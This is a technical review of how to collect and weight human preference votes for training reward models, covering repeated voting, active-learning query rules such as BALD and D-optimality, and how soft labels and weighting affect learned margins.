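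All the votes in these experiments were simulated, and each matched the true label with a probability of 0.6, so no item was more divisive than another. This leaves out the main difficulty with preferences, which is that some comparisons really divide people. Votes on such a comparison will stay close to evenly split, which keeps the label-uncertainty score near its maximum of 0.5, so the rule will keep selecting it for more votes. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that real items differ in difficulty and that real annotators make correlated errors.

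Whether it was better to repeat a vote or label a new item depended on how noisy the votes were and how much data the model already had. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 items and votes that were right 60% of the time, extra votes on those items improved the model more than new items did. With 50 items and votes that were right 80% of the time, new items were better. Repeating votes had a larger advantage when items were expensive to obtain, for example when preparing one cost three times as much as a vote. That advantage is probably small for preference data, because a language model can generate two responses cheaply and every annotator has to read both before voting.

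### Scoring new and old comparisons on one scale

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, put this choice into a single formula that ranks items with and without votes together. It extends CROWDLAB, their earlier method for estimating a consensus label from several annotators and a trained model. An item with votes scores

s = (w_M × q + w̄ / K + Σ w_j × c_j) / (w_M + w̄ + Σ w_j)

Here q is the model's probability for the current consensus label, K is the number of options, and c_j is the probability that this label is correct given annotator j's vote. The weight w_M reflects how often the model matches the consensus, w_j reflects how often annotator j agrees with other annotators, and w̄ is the average of the annotators' weights. For an item without votes, the annotators' terms drop out and the option the model rates most probable serves as the consensus. The items with the lowest scores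 get the next votes.

Suppose every weight is 1, an annotator's vote is right 80% of the time, and the model gives A a probability of 70%.

| Votes so far | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| One for A | 0.67 |
| One for B | 0.53 |
| 2–1 for A | 0.60 |
| 3–0 for A | 0.72 |
| 2–2 | 0.53 |
| 10–10 | 0.51 |

Most of these scores make sense. A single vote is worth checking before the team moves on to new comparisons if it contradicts the model, but not if it matches. The exception is the 10–10 comparison, which is scored as the most urgent of all.

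Goh and Mueller say their method treats one more label as less useful on an item that many annotators already disagree about. The term w̄/K is supposed to achieve this by pulling the scores of items with few votes towards 1/K, where K is the number of options. With ten options, 1/K is 0.1, well below the score of an item whose votes divide between two of them. But with two options, 1/K is 0.5, which is also where an evenly divided item ends up. If the team trusts its annotators equally, an evenly split comparison will always rank ahead of a new one with the same model prediction, and each further pair of opposing votes will move it further up the ranking. A team using the method on two-way preferences therefore needs to cap votes per comparison.

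The ActiveLab experiments used two datasets with more than two options. In one, simulated annotators chose which of four directions a robot should move and were wrong 15% of the time. The other, CIFAR-10H, has ten categories and real human votes. On both, ActiveLab produced more accurate classifiers for the same number of votes than random selection or selection by the model's uncertainty.

Goh and Mueller also compared ActiveLab, which allows repeated votes, with a method that only labels new items, using versions of the robot data with different error rates. ActiveLab did at least as well at every error rate, and they describe allowing repeated votes as vital when more than 20% of votes are wrong. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of repeated votes, because the other method also used a different score to choose new items. By comparison, the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's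 annotators would correspond to an error rate of about 16% if every comparison had a correct answer and annotators erred independently.

In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) place ActiveLab among the methods that treat disagreement as error. They observe that most work assumes variation among annotators is either all noise or all genuine, when a real set of votes usually contains both.

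### Stopping when the model matches the people

If a split vote can be the right answer, a different target is needed. *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023) proposes collecting votes where a model's uncertainty differs most from the annotators'. According to Gruber and colleagues, the method first trains a separate model to predict the entropy of annotators' votes, then selects the items where this prediction is furthest from the entropy of the main model's prediction.

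Suppose the entropy model predicts a 60–40 split, or 0.97 bits. If the main model also gives A about 60%, the gap between the two entropies is close to zero and the team collects no more votes, however uncertain the winner is. If the main model gives A 95%, its entropy is 0.29 bits, and the gap of 0.68 bits marks the comparison for more votes. The gap is similarly large when the main model is undecided about a comparison on which people should agree. The rule is for estimating the vote share, so the team stops collecting votes once the main model reproduces the split.

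Baumler and colleagues report that, on average across several datasets, the method needed at least 24% fewer annotations than either random selection or standard active querying. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) credit the method with accepting disagreement instead of attributing it to error, and extend the method with a model that has a separate output for each annotator.

For chatbot preferences, the entropy model is the weak point. The detectors that Zhang and colleagues trained ranked contested comparisons only a little better than chance, and a method that relies on such predictions will often collect votes on the wrong comparisons. Entropy also ignores which response is preferred. If the model gives A 80% and annotators would give B 80%, both entropies are 0.72 bits and the gap is zero, even though the model has the preference backwards. A team could reduce this risk by also collecting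 more votes wherever the first vote or two contradicts a confident model.

### Escalating in stages

The simplest alternative is to start with a few votes and add more only if they split. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* for TRIVIA+, a dataset for testing programs that look for claims in a model's answer that the source documents don't support. Two annotators classified each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. If they disagreed, two more annotators voted. If fewer than three of those four agreed, another two voted.

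They used this procedure for about a third of the data. They then used the Dawid-Skene model to identify and remove several weak annotators, and collected three votes on each remaining item.

After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, pairs who agreed would be right at least 92% of the time, so annotators probably shared some mistakes. A rule that ends voting when two annotators agree can't detect shared mistakes, such as when both miss the same detail in a long document.

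The same rule works well for finding the winner of a two-way comparison. If 80% of people prefer A, the rule uses 2.8 votes on average, picks A 91% of the time and B 6% of the time, and otherwise ends in a 3–3 tie. Collecting three votes on every comparison takes slightly more votes and picks B 10% of the time.

Stopping on agreement is a poor way to find contested comparisons. When the population is evenly divided, half of the comparisons stop at 2–0 and only one in eight reaches 3–3. It also distorts the recorded shares. In the 80% example, the average share for A is 86%, because voting tends to end when the votes so far are lopsided. A team that stores these shares as soft labels will teach the reward model a stronger preference than people have. Training on each vote separately avoids this for a group of similar comparisons, since 80% of all the votes still go to A. However, comparisons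 that needed more votes then count for more.

For preference data, a reasonable procedure is to start with three votes and stop at 3–0 if the team only needs a label. At 2–1, the team collects two more. A 4–1 result is good enough for most purposes, and at 3–2 the team can accept the comparison as contested, which is 67% likely according to the table above. Anything that depends heavily on that judgment, such as a test item or a policy about refusals, may justify ten or twenty votes. Without those extra votes, the procedure takes four votes on average if 80% of people prefer one response, and 4.5 if they divide evenly. HelpSteer2 uses a similar rule for adding annotators.

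If the annotator population is evenly divided on a comparison, a panel of three will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, so the team should buy extra votes on a random sample of its 3–0 comparisons to see how many are really contested. It should also collect a fixed number of votes on another random sample, regardless of the early votes, to measure vote shares without the distortion from early stopping.

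### Rewriting the instructions instead

When annotators keep disagreeing on the same kind of comparison, the instructions may be unclear, for example about how to weigh helpfulness against harm when one response refuses. Fixing one sentence of the instructions could then resolve more of the disagreement than collecting hundreds of votes.

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find and fix such gaps cheaply. Two education experts had written a codebook of definitions and examples for sorting mathematics tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Six language models from different companies used its first version to label 6,595 remarks. The researchers measured the models' disagreement on each remark as the entropy of the six labels divided by the maximum possible entropy, so a 3–3 split scores 0.39 and six different labels score 1.

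They then tried several ways of using the disagreements to revise the codebook and had the six models apply each version to 4,032 remarks that the experts had already labeled.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, checked and edited by experts | 52.0–53.7% |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions about the disagreements (best version) | 60.5% |
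| Revised from experts' labels and reasons on disputed remarks | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision after six months | 57.8% |

For the most accurate version, each expert labeled 60 disputed remarks and explained each choice, which took just under three hours. A language model turned the explanations into new rules for 24 categories. The models' disagreement could show where the codebook was unclear but not which reading the experts intended, which is probably why revision without their input achieved nothing.

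The three hours understate the work involved, because each expert had already spent about 300 hours on the project and drew on that experience when explaining their choices. The study covers only one project. It also had no comparison group of experts labeling randomly chosen remarks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from concentrating on disagreements. Accuracy was measured as agreement between language models and the experts, and a codebook that suits language models may help human annotators less.

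A team that collects preferences could follow the same steps with its annotators' split votes, which are more direct evidence of confusion than disagreement among models is. It would pick a varied set of split comparisons, ask the people responsible for the instructions to judge them and explain why, and revise the instructions based on their reasons. He et al. mention an earlier system, Revolt, that used disagreement among crowd workers to clarify definitions in this way.

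The team should then collect new votes on a sample of the same comparisons and keep them separate from the old ones. If agreement rises only because the new instructions favor the shorter answer, the new votes don't measure how many people prefer that answer.

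## Choosing which new comparisons to label

Unlabeled comparisons are easy to generate. If a language model writes ten responses to each of 500 prompts, pairing the responses to each prompt gives 22,500 comparisons. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) used pools of about that size and labeled between 125 and 1,000 comparisons per round. In each round, a query rule scores every candidate, annotators judge the highest-ranked ones, and the team retrains its reward model.

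### What each rule picks

Suppose a team has K reward models. For a new comparison, p̄ is the average probability they give to a vote for A, and H is the entropy of a two-way vote. Three common rules are:

- Predictive entropy: pick the highest H(p̄).
- Smallest margin: pick the lowest |r_A − r_B|, using the average rewards.
- Mutual information: pick the highest H(p̄) − (1/K) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_K)].

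The mutual-information rule is usually called BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", where the disagreement is among models rather than annotators. With a single Bradley-Terry model, the entropy and margin rules rank comparisons the same way, because entropy is highest at a margin of 0, which is a 50% prediction, and falls as the margin moves away from 0.

In this example, an ensemble of four reward models scores a pool of three comparisons. The near-tie is two summaries of an article that differ by a few words, and all four models give it a margin of 0. The settled contested pair is the necklace comparison, after the models have been trained on enough similar comparisons that all four predict 60% of people prefer the longer answer. The unfamiliar pair is two answers to a question about Estonian inheritance law, which the training data didn't cover. Two models give it a margin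 of 3 and two give it −1.

| Comparison | Average prediction for A | Predictive entropy (bits) | Size of average margin | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Settled contested pair | 60% | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar pair | 61% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

The entropy and margin rules both pick the near-tie first, then the necklace comparison, and the unfamiliar pair last. BALD picks the unfamiliar pair and gives the other two a score of 0, because the four models predict the same vote split for each of them. It would also give the unfamiliar pair a 0 if all four models had made the same wrong prediction about Estonian law.

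### How much a vote reveals

The theoretical case for labeling near-ties comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If p is the probability that a vote favors a given option, the Fisher information one vote carries about the margin is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. After 100 votes, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 0.20 for an evenly split comparison and 0.33 for a 90–10 one, so the lopsided comparison needs 2.8 times as many votes for the same precision. Shen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner gives little information about how good either player is.

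But a team doesn't usually want to know the margin of one comparison. It wants to learn what makes responses good in general. Shen and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, which they take from the last hidden layer of the reward model. If x_A and x_B are the features of the two responses, a vote contributes

p(1 − p) × (x_A − x_B)(x_A − x_B)ᵀ

to the information about the weights. With a single feature this is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the responses. Suppose that feature is the number of factual errors, and each extra error lowers the reward by 0.8.

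| Difference in errors | Vote for the better response | p(1 − p) | Information about the penalty per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Votes vary most when two responses are equally accurate, but those votes can't be used to measure how much people mind errors. The best comparison in the table is one that 92% of people would decide the same way. This is why Shen and colleagues recommend comparing responses whose rewards differ moderately.

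With many features, some near-ties are very informative. If one response is much more accurate and the other much clearer, and these advantages cancel out, p is 0.5 but the feature differences are large, so a vote is direct evidence of how people trade accuracy against clarity. The two nearly identical summaries are also a near-tie, but their features hardly differ, so a vote on them provides almost no information. A rule based only on the margin treats both pairs the same.

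Shen and colleagues' preferred rule, D-optimality, scores a whole batch by the determinant of its summed information matrix, which is large only if the batch covers many directions. For example, take a batch of two evenly split comparisons. If the responses in each differ only in length, by one unit, the batch gives 0.5 units of information about length and none about tone, so the determinant is 0. If one pair differs by one unit in length and the other by one unit in tone, the batch gives 0.25 units about each, and the determinant is 0.0625. A "past-aware" version adds the information from votes the team already has, so it stops choosing comparisons that mainly inform weights already well estimated.

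### Getting every order right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the strongest recent case for labeling near-ties, but with a different goal. They assume that every response has one true reward and that no two compared responses tie exactly. They want to get the sign of every margin right, so that the reward model orders every pair correctly. If the estimated margin is 3 and its confidence interval runs from 1 to 5, the order is already clear and the interval's width doesn't matter. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 is much narrower but leaves the order open.

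Their practical rule picks the comparison with the highest value of

confidence width − |estimated margin|

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The score is positive only if the interval includes 0. Using the spread of the four reward models as a rough width, the near-tie in the pool above scores 0, the necklace comparison −0.41 and the unfamiliar pair 1. So this rule picks the unfamiliar pair, like BALD. The paper's slogan that near-ties are informative makes the method sound closer to smallest-margin selection than it is.

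Zhao and Jun use a simple example to show how much their rule can reduce the number of votes needed. The example has d comparisons with nothing in common, all with a true margin of 1 except one with a small margin ε. A rule that always narrows the widest interval spreads its votes almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² votes. Their rule drops each comparison once its order is clear and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 votes versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

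But about half of those 200 votes go to the one hard comparison, where a margin of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer one response and 47.5% the other. For most products, a mistake there matters less than a mistake on a comparison that 95% of people would decide the same way, yet the theory counts both equally. A team could keep the rule's main advantage by ignoring any comparison whose whole interval lies close to 0.

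### When one score can't represent the split

The argument from Fisher information also assumes that annotators share one reward and that their votes split because of noise. Suppose instead that half of annotators like long answers and half like short ones. On the necklace comparison, the longer response has a margin of 2 for the first group and −2 for the second, so 88% of the first group and 12% of the second vote for it. Overall, the vote splits evenly, so a reward model with one score per response learns a margin of 0.

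The entropy and margin rules will select comparisons like this in every round, because their scores depend on the prediction and not on how much evidence supports it. After 400 votes on comparisons that differ by one unit of length, the team knows the average weight on length is within about 0.2 of zero. More votes will only narrow that range a little.

BALD and past-aware D-optimality eventually select other comparisons because they account for earlier votes. They still can't identify the two groups, because they measure information about the weights of a model that has no weight for who is voting.

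If the team records who cast each vote and fits a model with two groups, the same comparison becomes useful again. A new annotator's vote on it provides 0.47 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which group that person belongs to. So whether a contested comparison is worth labeling depends partly on whether the model can represent differences between annotators.

### Separate predictions for each annotator

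*ACTOR* puts this into practice with one output layer, or head, for each annotator on top of a shared language model. Each vote trains only the head of the person who cast it, along with the shared layers. Wang and Plank tested several query scores built from the heads:

- Individual entropy is H(p_a), where p_a is the prediction for annotator a. The rule picks a person and an item together.
- Group entropy adds up the normalized outputs of all the heads, turns the sum into one probability and takes its entropy.
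- Vote variance is the variance of the labels that the heads predict.

Suppose the model gives one annotator a 90% chance of preferring the longer necklace answer and another a 10% chance. Each annotator's entropy is fairly low, at 0.47 bits, because the model predicts each vote with high confidence. But group entropy is 1 bit and vote variance is 0.25, the highest possible values. Group entropy would also be 1 bit if the model gave each annotator a 50% chance. Group entropy therefore has much the same weakness as predictive entropy, since it can keep selecting disagreements that the model can already predict.

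In the experiments, group entropy still worked reasonably well on both datasets, while individual entropy did well on only one. Both datasets contained hate-speech labels, not comparisons of responses. One had 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labeled by the same six people. The other had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by at least three of 18 annotators. For scores that rank items rather than people, Wang and Plank found it better to have every available annotator label a selected item than to ask one person and cover more items.

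The largest reported saving was 70% of the annotation budget. Performance leveled off after about 25 rounds, when the model had used around 30% of the labels. In one case, a model trained on labels chosen by the vote-variance rule scored an F1 of 52.3 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms), measured against the majority label, compared with 55.8 when trained on all the labels.

The saving is relative to buying every label, so it doesn't measure what the query rule adds. On the Gab data, Wang and Plank saw no obvious difference between the rules, including random selection, in predicting the majority label. On the Brexit data, random selection was slightly better than group entropy at predicting how much annotators disagreed. Most of the 70% may reflect diminishing returns from more labels. The evidence for separate heads is stronger, because a model with them tracked disagreement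 far better than models with one output, even with randomly chosen labels.

The method needs the same annotators to stay available long enough to train a head for each. Wang and Plank also simulated the querying with existing labels, and they leave open whether the predicted disagreement would hold for a different group of people.

### Near-ties against large gaps

Experiments on preference data have reached conflicting conclusions about whether to label pairs with small or large predicted gaps. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing pairs with small gaps worked better than choosing at random, and that choosing pairs with large gaps worked worse. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommended pairs with large gaps. The studies differ in who supplied the labels and what the labels were for.

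| Study | Source of labels | What the labels trained | Test | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A reward model | Language model, with DPO | Win rate against GPT-4's answers | Smallest predicted margin |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models | Reward model | Ranking 500 responses per prompt, and picking the best | Moderate gaps and varied features |
| Zhao and Jun | People, one fixed label each | Linear reward model | Held-out human labels, and picking the best of 8 responses | Confidence width minus margin |
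| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Language model with DPO, and a reward model | Four general benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 | Large predicted gap |

Melikidze and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they tested the same selections with both kinds of training. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 open-weight models and used an ensemble to estimate a range for each response's reward. Every prompt got one comparison, so the selection rules chose which two responses to compare, not which prompts to label.

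Suppose the ensemble estimates the rewards of three responses as 2 ± 0.5, 1 ± 0.5 and −1 ± 1. InfoMax, an uncertainty rule, picks the pair whose predicted vote has the widest range. Here that is the first and second responses, where the first's probability of winning could be anywhere from 50% to 88%. DeltaUCB, one of the paper's own rules, picks the pair with the largest plausible reward gap, which is the first and third responses. DRTS, another of the paper's rules, draws random rewards from the plausible range and pairs a response that comes out best with one that comes out worst.

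| Selection rule | Gain on four benchmarks after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Qwen 32B over Qwen 0.6B, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Gains are measured against the starting model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as too small to count. InfoMax did clearly worse than random selection for DPO. For the reward model, it led random selection by 0.019, just under the 0.02 threshold. The rules that select for large gaps won for both DPO and the reward model.

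The method in the last row pairs a response from a large model with one from a tiny model of the same family and assumes that the large model's is better. It used no annotators and produced the highest average score after DPO. When the gap between the models is that large, the label is predictable, and a vote that is 95% certain in advance carries only 0.29 bits of information. So the DPO results seem to be better evidence of what kind of contrast the training needs than of which votes are worth paying for. For the reward model, the same unlabeled data did much worse than random pairs, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

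Yang and colleagues also used DPO, so the training method can't explain why they found the opposite. Part of the reason is probably how they defined the margin. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a single model and measured the margin with that same model's DPO rewards. Those rewards ordered even the largest-margin pairs correctly only 63% of the time, and the smallest-margin pairs 55%. A small margin was therefore weak evidence that two responses were equally good. It marked pairs that the model hadn't yet learned to tell apart but could learn to from labels.

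In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a separate ensemble predicted the gap, and the 30 source models ranged widely in ability. So a large predicted gap was more likely to reflect a real difference in quality, and it didn't mean that the model to be trained on the pair had already learned that difference.

The source of the labels also matters. Yang and colleagues used PairRM, a small reward model, as the annotator. Its preferences were also the ground truth in one of their two evaluations, so by that standard its labels were correct even on close pairs. A human annotator, by contrast, will contradict the majority 45% of the time on a comparison that divides the population 55–45. Yang and colleagues also scored the results with GPT-4, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from copying PairRM, but neither evaluation shows how well the rule works with noisy votes.

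Zhao and Jun's main experiment is the only one of the four that uses human votes. They trained a linear reward model on frozen features from Gemma 2, a small open-weight language model, labeling 50 comparisons at a time from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The model predicted held-out votes better when their rule chose the comparisons than when any of five alternatives did. Plain smallest-margin selection did worse at first but caught up later, while D-optimal selection started well and then stalled. This would make sense if estimated margins are unreliable until the model has seen a fair amount of data. When the reward model picked the best of eight responses, the new rule again did best on average, but its advantage over D-optimality was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

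Shen and colleagues found that D-optimality performed better and more consistently than entropy, largest-gap selection and a batch version of BALD. Their labels came from reward models, so persistent differences among people couldn't affect the results. They tested how well a model ranked 500 responses to the same prompt, and the score depended on the whole order. A rule that only compares the best responses with the worst gives the model less information about the middle.

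On problems with one correct answer, the choice between uncertain and confident comparisons seems to matter less. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for choosing which comparisons to label on grade-school mathematics. After four rounds of training, one base model reached 34.6% accuracy with random selection, 36.6% with an entropy rule and 37.3% with a rule that favors pairs where the model's preference is most certain. A mixture of the entropy and certainty rules reached 39.4%. On harder competition problems, random selection was slightly ahead of all three after the first round.

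These experiments all measure whether a model picks or produces better responses. None tests whether the chosen comparisons help a model predict vote shares, so they can't show which comparisons to label when the aim is to learn how people's votes split.

### Redundant queries in a batch

Scoring each comparison separately leads to redundant labels when a team labels hundreds at once. If an ensemble is uncertain about one pair of answers on Estonian inheritance law, it will be about as uncertain about every other pair on the same prompt, so BALD gives them all high scores. Labeling one pair would lower the scores of the rest, but the team has already sent the whole batch to annotators.

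Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, measured this with human votes on summaries of Reddit posts. The pool held about 93,000 comparisons but about 14,000 distinct prompts. A typical BALD batch had only about 70% as many distinct prompts as comparisons, and on new Reddit posts BALD did no better than random selection.

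Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those the team has already chosen:

score = mutual information + β × [log D − ψ(n + 1)/d]

D measures how far the prompt is from its nearest neighbors in the whole pool, so it is large for unusual prompts. n is the number of prompts already chosen from that neighborhood, and d is the number of dimensions in the model's representation of a prompt. The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and β sets the size of the bonus. Each time the method adds a comparison to the batch, it updates n but keeps the mutual information fixed, so nearby prompts drop in the ranking without any retraining.

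For most of the experiment, every comparison in a BAL-PM batch had a different prompt. The method matched random selection with 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts. When Melo and colleagues tested the same reward models on summaries of news articles, which weren't in the training data, the reduction was 68%. BALD also beat random selection on the news articles, though by less. When language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters supplied the features, the reduction on Reddit stayed at 31% to 33%, and BALD still showed no benefit.

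Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a bonus for unusual prompts can favor nonsense. If nonsensical prompts lie far apart in the model's representation, the method will select them for labeling.

Even without duplicates, a batch can have a poor balance of categories. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people using 28 emotion categories. They trained a small output layer on the annotators' vote shares and used 30 plausible versions of it like an ensemble. In their active-learning test, BALD, entropy and random selection each chose 500 comments per round for 20 rounds. A few emotions are common in the dataset and many are rare, and BALD failed to keep a workable balance among them.

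The same model's uncertainty was useful for other purposes. In selective prediction, where a model answers only when its uncertainty is low and leaves the rest to a person, Inoshita and Ueno's method beat an ordinary ensemble and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its uncertainty was also a better guide to its mistakes, and its predictions were closer to the annotators' vote shares. Its average uncertainty about each emotion correlated at 0.49 with how often people disagreed about that emotion, against 0.29 for the ensemble. That analysis covered only 23 emotions, so the 95% interval for the 0.49 was wide, from 0.10 to 0.78.

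These results are compatible because selective prediction only has to rank a fixed set of comments by how likely the model is to be wrong, while a query rule also changes what the model trains on next. If uncertainty is high for certain emotions, the rule keeps adding those comments, and the imbalance grows each round. The same could happen with preference data if reward models disagree more about poems than about code. A team can guard against this by setting a quota for each type of prompt. An uncertainty score that works well for deciding when to abstain may not work well for choosing what to label.

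### Matching the rule to the aim

A team that wants to learn the distribution of votes has reason to label comparisons on which it expects annotators to disagree. A model can't learn how people divide over length or tone from comparisons on which they agree. The team should record who cast each vote, collect several votes on at least some comparisons, and stop labeling a type of comparison once the model predicts its vote share well. It should also label some comparisons that it expects to be uncontested, so that the model doesn't learn that people disagree about everything.

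When the aim is one ranking for everybody, predicted disagreement between annotators is often a reason not to label a comparison. If annotators are evenly split, a vote gives a noisy label, and it matters little which response wins. The labeling budget is better spent on comparisons where the reward models disagree with one another, spread over many prompts. The exception is a comparison whose responses differ greatly in ways that offset each other, because labeling it shows how people weigh one quality against another. For DPO, the evidence supports choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality, and if the difference is obvious enough, the team may not need an annotator.

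A team should set aside a random sample of comparisons for testing, whichever query rule it uses. The rule selects unusual comparisons by design, so their rate of disagreement is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole pool. The team should also train a baseline model on randomly chosen comparisons. BALD looked well founded in theory but did no better than random selection on the Reddit summaries.

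## Giving contested comparisons less weight in training

Whichever comparisons a team labels, annotators will split 3–2 on some of them. The team can then drop the comparison, give its majority label less weight, train on the soft label 0.6, or model the noise by assuming that some votes are mistakes and adjusting the loss to allow for them. These treatments lead to different rewards.

### What each loss does to the margin

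Let m be the reward margin in favor of the response the majority chose. With a weight w on the majority label, and with a soft label of 0.6, the losses are

weighted loss = −w log σ(m)

soft-label loss = −0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log σ(−m)

Training moves the margin in whichever direction lowers the loss. Differentiating each loss with respect to m and reversing the sign gives the size of the push:

weighted: w(1 − σ(m))

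soft label: 0.6(1 − σ(m)) − 0.4σ(m) = 0.6 − σ(m)

With weighting, the comparison pushes the margin up however large it already is, and a smaller w only slows the growth. With the soft label, the push is zero at a margin of 0.405, where σ(m) is 0.6, and the comparison pushes larger margins back down.

For the noise model, suppose each vote has a 20% chance of being the opposite of what the annotator prefers. A vote for A then has probability 0.8σ(m) + 0.2(1 − σ(m)), and the loss is the average over the five votes. The table gives the push per comparison:

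| Margin | Majority label, full weight | Majority label, weight 0.51 | Soft label 0.6 | Noise model, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.405 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.35 | −0.03 |

Training with the noise model also stops changing the margin when it reaches 0.69, because that margin corresponds to a real preference of 67%, which would produce a 60% vote at that error rate. Training hardly changes a margin of −4, because the noise model treats most of the votes for A as errors.

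In practice, a reward model learns from many similar comparisons, and some of them have the opposite label. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer the longer answer on every prompt like the necklace one, that five people vote on each, and that the reward model learns a single margin for all of them. The treatments then lead to these predictions:

| Treatment | Predicted share preferring the longer answer |
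|---|---|
| Soft labels, or every vote separately | 60% |
| Every vote, corrected for 20% errors | 67% |
| Majority labels, full weight | 68% |
| Majority labels weighted 0.51, 0.64 and 0.88 for 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 | 70% |
| Majority labels weighted 0.03, 0.28 and 1 | 81% |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 88% |

Giving contested comparisons less weight makes the exaggeration worse. The shorter answer wins 40% of the 3–2 votes but only 12% of the unanimous ones, so down-weighting the 3–2 votes discounts most of the evidence that some people prefer short answers. The reward model is then less accurate than it would be without weighting, unless the annotators are looking for one correct answer.

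### Dropping the contested comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran an early test of dropping contested comparisons in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, some with more than 20 votes, to build four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement among annotators, another had the lowest, a third covered a range of agreement levels, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

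The set with a spread of agreement produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the rewards with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the best version of each model:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
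| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the easy comparisons seems to have taught the model more about factual consistency than about coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. So a team that drops contested comparisons may lose its best evidence about some qualities. The individual correlations are less reliable. The random and spread sets had nearly the same distribution of agreement, but their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35 respectively, so other differences between the samples must matter a lot.

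Contested comparisons may still be useful despite the poor result for the low-agreement set. Annotators split 11–11 on one comparison in the data, and any single winner for such a pair is arbitrary. The study didn't test soft labels, which would have recorded such a pair as an even split.

### From reliability scores to weights

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which Huang and colleagues proposed in July 2026, combines dropping with weighting. It works in five steps:

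1. Fit the Dawid-Skene model to all the votes, with "A", "tie" and "B" as the possible true labels. This gives each annotator a reliability score.
2. Use the most probable true label for training, and remove the comparison if that label is a tie.
3. Set aside the tie votes and add up the reliabilities of the annotators who chose A. Dividing by the total for both sides gives a weighted vote share, P.
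4. Calculate the consistency s = 1 − H(P), where H is the entropy in bits.
5. Multiply the DPO loss by w = (1 + tanh(s/λ))/2, where λ sets the scale.

With λ at 1 and equally reliable annotators, the formula gives the weights of 0.51, 0.64 and 0.88 in the table of predictions above. The weight can't fall below 0.5, so the reduction is mild, and a unanimous comparison counts only 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 one. Differences in reliability have little effect on the weight. Most of MultiPref's annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. If the three annotators who chose A each score 0.8 and the other two 0.5, P rises from 0.60 to 0.71, but the weight rises only from 0.51 to 0.56.

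Huang and colleagues added the method to DPO and two related training methods, and tried each with two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models and two datasets. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult ones. Both use an automatic judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, rose in all 12 combinations, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose in 10.

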